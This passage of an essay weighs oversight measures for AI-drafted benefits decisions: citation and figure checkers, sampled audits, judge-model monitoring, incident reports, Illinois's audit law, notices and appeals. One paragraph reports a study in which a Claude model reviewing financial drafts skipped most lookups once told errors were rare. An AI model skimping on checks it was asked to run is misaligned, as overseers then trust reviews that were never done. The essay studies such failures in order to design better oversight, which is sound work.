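Official approval may also cover less than users assume. Williams (2026) writes in *From Process to Evidence* that approval by the New York courts' technology division covers an AI tool's technical safety but not its suitability for any particular task. Approval goes out of date quickly. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers change models after release, and that organisations change the documents and instructions around them. The system a regulator inspected may therefore not be the one running a week later.

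In the benefits office, a test on past claims would show how often the model misreads payslips or misapplies rules. The test would reveal missing rent only if it included long files. If the office took its correct answers from decisions based on the same outdated manual, the test would count refusing the family's claim as correct.

### Checking drafts against their sources

Software can check every draft before it goes out. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) divides the checking of medical answers into three steps. The software first looks for a citation covering each claim, then checks that the quoted words appear in the source. In the last and least reliable step, another language model judges whether the quotation supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicts it.

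*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 model set-ups on legal citations, some of them deliberately corrupted. When Verma replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document, the models noticed at least 93% of the time. When he changed only the page number, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They often accepted the wrong page because it was on the right topic.

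A checker that catches more errors may also raise more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong page numbers but also flagged 35% of valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4% of valid citations but caught just 37% of the wrong pages. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations have the wrong page. GPT-4o would issue about 362 warnings, of which 30 would be right. Claude would issue about 57, of which 18 would be right. A lawyer using GPT-4o would find that 11 out of 12 warnings are false and would probably soon stop reading them.

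Letting the checker search for evidence helps. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave models access to legal databases. GPT-5 then caught 84% of planted errors, including 95% of altered quotations but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Its F1 score, which combines the catch rate *R* with the share of warnings that are right, *P*, was 55%. Since

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

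Only about 41% of the system's warnings were counted as correct. Some of the others may also have been right, because the system found mistakes in the original briefs. It took an average of 15 steps to check each excerpt, and it did worse where it couldn't get page numbers without a commercial subscription.

A model may also skip the check. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI drafts for wrong financial figures and could look up the originals. When the researchers told it truthfully that 2% of drafts contained an error, it looked up nothing three times out of four. Nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error. An organisation should therefore program the lookups into the software instead of letting the model decide whether to do them.

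Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and all seven they missed were deletions. Software that reads the whole file can look for rent and compare what it finds with the draft, provided someone has told it that rent matters. Williams, like Relins and Birks, therefore goes slightly too far in thinking that finding an omission means redoing the work.

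#### A simulation with food benefits

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for a benefits office. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, helps poor American households buy food. From October 2027, a state will have to pay for part of these benefits if its overpayments and underpayments together reach 6% of the total.

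Chohlas-Wood used federal records to simulate three ways for staff to check cases before payment. In one, a statistical model ranks households by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest files for errors. In another, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. In the third, reviewers check the flags in order of risk and then search the files without flags.

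| Method | States brought below 6%, out of 27* |
|---|---|
| Searching the riskiest files | 25 |
| Checking AI flags | 19 |
| Both | 26 |

*Including the District of Columbia.

Where both methods worked, searching the riskiest files typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. These results depend heavily on Chohlas-Wood's assumptions. He assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file, and that a reviewer could check a flag in five minutes and correct 80% of the real errors. He also assumed that searching one part of a file would take ten minutes and succeed half the time. The combination stayed cheaper in most states when he varied these figures, but he says AI's ability to find such errors is still largely unproven.

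AI flags alone did worst because files contain no sign of some errors, such as income from an undeclared job. When Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI could detect those errors too, flags alone were enough in all 27 places.

### Rereading a random sample

The SNAP records include undeclared income because state auditors check more than the existing file. Every month, states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits. Auditors re-examine each file, interview the household again and gather new information about its circumstances. They record where each error occurred and how it arose, so states can distinguish careless data entry from unreported income.

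This is the most thorough of the measures and the most likely to find the cleaner's undeclared job, but it is expensive and does not correct errors for households outside the sample. The SNAP error rate also leaves out people whom a state wrongly refused, because they receive no benefits. Attaching penalties to the rate can have side effects, as some states, according to Chohlas-Wood, have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme to avoid the new costs.

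A sample shows only the errors that got past the reviewers. Planting errors can show how many the reviewers stop. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses both methods to evaluate software that looks for mistakes in scientific papers. The researchers inspected all 316 problems the software had flagged in 60 papers to learn what share were real. They then planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to learn what share the software caught, which they could not have learned from the flags alone.

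The benefits office can use an audit to test the estimate it gets from planted mistakes. Suppose its reviewers correct 60 real mistakes in a month and catch 40% of the planted ones. If real mistakes are equally easy to spot, the drafts contained about 150 (60/0.4), and about 90 got through. Auditors then reread 400 of the month's 10,000 decisions and find 12 mistakes, which suggests that about 300 got through. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so the planted mistakes were probably easier to catch than real ones. The office should replace them with copies of the mistakes the auditors found.

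Litvak concedes that he doesn't know how his planted errors compare with those in real papers. Any organisation that plants errors without also rereading a sample has the same problem.

The auditors' records should also help the office find out why review failed. For research done by AI, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether a person reviewed each output, how much AI helped with the review, how serious any defect was and how long it took to find. The benefits office could record the same details. If most missed errors come from cases where reviewers relied on software flags, the office has found a weakness in the flags as well as in the drafts.

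### Monitoring by capability

One language model may do several jobs in the same office, and a fault in the model can affect all of them without being obvious in any. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) base their proposal on this risk.

Hospitals traditionally monitor one tool at a time. A program that predicts sepsis, for example, learns from the records of particular patients and becomes less accurate as the patient population changes, so the hospital watches for that decline. A general-purpose model is not trained for one hospital task in one population. Its performance may instead vary with the instructions, the length of a document or new medical knowledge, and a weakness in one of its abilities can affect every task for which staff use that ability.

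Kellogg and colleagues propose grouping tasks by the capability they use. Their list includes summarising, extracting information, classifying, supporting decisions, simplifying, translating and retrieving documents. A hospital would set different monitoring priorities for each capability. For summaries, it would track factual accuracy, how well the model handles different inputs, and how often staff edit the result. For decision support, it would also track the quality of the reasoning and whether the model declines unsafe or uncertain requests. For every capability, it would compare results between groups of patients.

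In two-tier monitoring, automatic measures and "judge" models screen outputs frequently and cheaply, and people examine the flagged cases. If performance drops, a named person has to find the cause. The fix may be a better instruction or a change to the documents, either of which is often quicker than replacing the model. Staff then test the fix on stored examples from every affected task, since it may help one task and harm another.

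In an example the researchers invented, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, turn consultations into notes and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in each task. The hospital discovers only after combining the reports that the model omits information when the input exceeds a certain length. The hospital then adds a step that shortens the input, which fixes the problem in all three tasks.

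#### What combining the reports can reveal or hide

The benefits office could find the missing rent in the same way. Suppose it uses one model to draft decisions, summarise files and write letters, and each task normally produces ten reports of missing information a month. One month, each task produces 15. If reports arrive independently, a single task would reach 15 or more by chance in about 8% of months, so a manager might ignore it. The three tasks together, which normally produce 30 reports, would reach 45 or more by chance in less than 1% of months.

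But combining the figures can also hide a fault. If reports about decisions double to 20 while the other two tasks stay at ten each, the decision figure has about a 0.3% chance of arising randomly, but the combined total of 40 has about a 5% chance. Kellogg and colleagues call continued task-by-task monitoring impractical and undesirable, except for very high-risk uses. Counting reports both ways takes almost no extra work, though, so the office should do it.

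Another weakness of the two-tier design is that people who look only at flagged cases never see the errors the judge model misses. Kellogg and colleagues recognise that people must periodically check the judge, and reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases would be a good way to do it. Monitoring can also miss uses that staff invented and never reported, so the researchers suggest rewarding staff who register them.

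Their paper is a proposal and contains no trial. They expect professionals to share known faults between institutions, because many hospitals use the same models and a vendor may change a model without notice. The case for sharing them is good, but no one has yet measured the benefit.

### Incident reports and independent audits

Organisations usually start sharing information about faults with an incident report, which describes what went wrong so that others can avoid it. These reports can alert a provider to a fault that no single customer could explain. However, someone must first notice the harm, and an underpaid claimant may not. The number of reports also can't show how common a fault is, since a careful office may report more incidents than a careless one.

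In an independent audit, outsiders examine whether an organisation has the controls it promised and whether they work, and they can do this before an incident occurs. Illinois became the first American state to require such audits for AI developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026.

Illinois's frontier AI law regulates large developers and doesn't require anyone to audit each professional use of a model. It applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From January 2028, independent auditors must check every year whether they comply, and the companies must publish redacted summaries of the audits. They must also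 report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A benefits office with an outdated manual is far outside the Illinois law's scope. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the law will probably affect business customers indirectly, through new disclosures and changes to vendors' contracts. But an audit of whether a company has guarded against catastrophe won't measure how often the model misreads the office's payslips.

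A representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that the audits would require "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the House sponsor answers that specialised firms and large accounting companies can do the work. The availability of auditors does not show that two of them would reach the same verdict.

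The other objection is cost. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) quotes the head of a start-up coalition, who called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few lawyers. The revenue threshold largely answers this objection, because only very large companies must pay for audits. The audit requirement starts in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so nobody can yet say whether the law makes developers safer.

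The benefits office could commission its own audit. A good auditor would compare the manual with current law and find the outdated income limit, rather than just count training certificates and signed checklists. Williams found a similar reliance on procedure throughout the New York courts' rules on AI, which prescribe training, checklists and careful review where evidence about error rates is missing. The auditor should therefore ask for the results of the sampled review and repeat part of it.

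### Notices and appeals

A claimant knows some things about her case better than any auditor, but the office has to show her the facts it used so she can check them. Disclosing that AI helped write the decision doesn't show her where to look for mistakes. If the notice lists incorrect figures, such as "monthly wages: $2,100" and "rent: $0", she can spot both mistakes in a minute. An entry like "medical costs: none" might also prompt someone to report expenses she didn't know counted.

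This kind of disclosure costs little, and it can catch an error before the first wrong payment if the office gives claimants time to reply. It does little to catch the misapplied rule or the outdated manual, because most claimants don't know the law. It will also help people less if they struggle with official letters, and overpaid claimants have a reason not to report the error.

If the claimant disagrees with the office, she needs a person who can reconsider the decision and change it. The person deciding her appeal can correct it for reasons that never appeared in the file. They can also correct the misapplied rule and, if they read the law instead of the manual, the refusal of the family. An officer who only rereads the same draft against the same manual would repeat the mistake.

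Appealing takes up the claimant's time, and she may go without money while she waits. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. The people who appeal are also a poor sample of those with errors in their cases, because nobody appeals against being overpaid. There may be few appeals because decisions are accurate or because the form is hard to find.

Appeals provide useful evidence if the office records why each one succeeded. If ten appeals succeed because rent was left out, the office should check other long files for the same problem. Otherwise it corrects only those ten payments, and people affected by the same error who didn't appeal still get the wrong amount.

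### Licensing the engineers

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes starting much earlier, by requiring engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. They would complete standard training, prove their competence, follow technical and ethical rules set by their profession, and risk losing their livelihood if their work fell below a minimum standard.

She argues that companies reward speed and profit, governments lack expertise, and people who sue technology companies have had little success. A licensed engineer would have professional duties to cite against an employer's instructions. If a manager wanted to sell a medical tool without proper tests, the engineer could refuse to build it on the grounds of malpractice.

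Sharma's main example is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, some in four weeks. Evaluators later found basic errors in how researchers had trained or tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for patients, although some were already in use.

This is good evidence of bad engineering but weak evidence for licensing engineers, since a rule requiring independent tests before use could have stopped the same tools. Licensing also hasn't stopped lawyers from citing invented cases in court filings. The strongest reason to add a licence is that it might protect engineers who object, which a test can't do.

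Licensing the provider's engineers would do little for the benefits office, because they can't know that the office's manual is out of date or that one claimant's rent is on page 90. Engineers and their employers would pay for the licensing system, and customers would probably face higher prices and less competition.

### Which measures can replace a reviewer

In the table, "case" means a measure can find the individual mistake. "Pattern" means it can show that such mistakes occur but leaves most of them uncorrected. A dash means it would probably miss the mistake.

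| Measure | Misread payslip | Misapplied rule | Missing rent | Undeclared job | Outdated manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern, with long files | – | – |
| Automatic checks | Case | Case, sometimes | Case, if told to look | – | – |
| Sampled review | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern, with interviews | Pattern, if auditors read the law |
| Capability-based monitoring | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern | – | – |
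| Incident reports | Pattern, if noticed | Pattern, if noticed | Pattern, if noticed | – | Pattern, if noticed |
| Independent audit | – | – | – | – | Pattern |
| Notice listing the figures | Case | – | Case | – | – |
| Human reconsideration | Case, on appeal | Case, on appeal | Case, on appeal | – | Case, if the officer reads the law |
| Licensing of engineers | – | – | – | – | – |

If the cleaner isn't in the sample, every measure misses her job. Even if she is, they may all miss it, because she can deny the job again and cash leaves few records. An office that promises to catch every error can't keep that promise with any of these measures.

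Automatic checks can replace a reviewer for facts that software can look up reliably, such as whether the wages in a draft match the payslip. Testing before use can justify letting a system act alone on narrow decisions that the office can easily reverse, which is the idea behind Utah's pilot. The office still needs to keep checking a sample of decisions to see whether the results hold, and to offer an appeal to people affected by mistakes. Appeals alone can't replace review, because people who don't suspect a mistake won't appeal.

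Sampled review, monitoring, incident reports and audits show whether mandatory review works, or whether removing it was safe. Finding a 3% error rate, however, does not reduce the harm unless the office makes changes in response.

None of the studies described here compares these measures on the same real decisions. Chohlas-Wood comes closest, but he only simulates different ways to choose what reviewers check. Verma, Liu and colleagues and Litvak measure how well AI catches errors, but they don't compare it with a professional who has the same text. In a broader review of 122 studies, Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them, and that work on governance measured neither oversight nor redress.

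A food-assistance agency could run the missing comparison because it already pays auditors to interview a random sample of households. It could randomly assign claims to either full review or automatic checks with review of only the flagged drafts, and spend the same amount on each group. If the model had done well enough in earlier tests, a third group could get decisions without prior review but with an easy appeal. Auditors would count wrong payments and wrong refusals in every group.

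The last table sets these measures beside closed data, professional review and liability.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | When it acts | Who mainly pays | Evidence it leaves | Can it replace case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed data | Invented facts, leaks or planted text, depending on the limit | Before harm | Deployer | Document lists, access logs | No |
| Professional review | Errors the reviewer can recognise | Before harm | Deployer | Edits and a signature | It is case-by-case review |
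| Testing before use | Frequent faults in a known task | Before harm | Provider or deployer | Error rates on test cases | For narrow, reversible decisions |
| Automatic checks | Wrong figures, quotations and citations | Before harm | Deployer | A log of each check | For facts that software can look up |
| Sampled review with planted errors | Review that has stopped working | Mostly after | Deployer | Error rates and catch rates | No |
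| Capability-based monitoring | Faults shared by several tasks | Mostly after | Deployer | Trends over time | No |
| Incident reports | Harm that someone has noticed | After | Organisation that reports | Descriptions of events | No |
| Independent audit | Missing or ineffective controls | Before or after | Audited organisation | An outsider's report | No |
| Disclosure | Errors the person affected can recognise | Before or after | Deployer | A copy of the notice | No |
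| Human reconsideration | Errors the person affected contests | Mostly after | Deployer and person affected | Reasons for each reversal | Not on its own |
| Licensing of engineers | Careless design | Before harm | Engineers and employers | Licence and disciplinary records | No |
| Liability | Harm that someone can prove | After, though the threat works before | Losing party | Judgments and some settlements | No |
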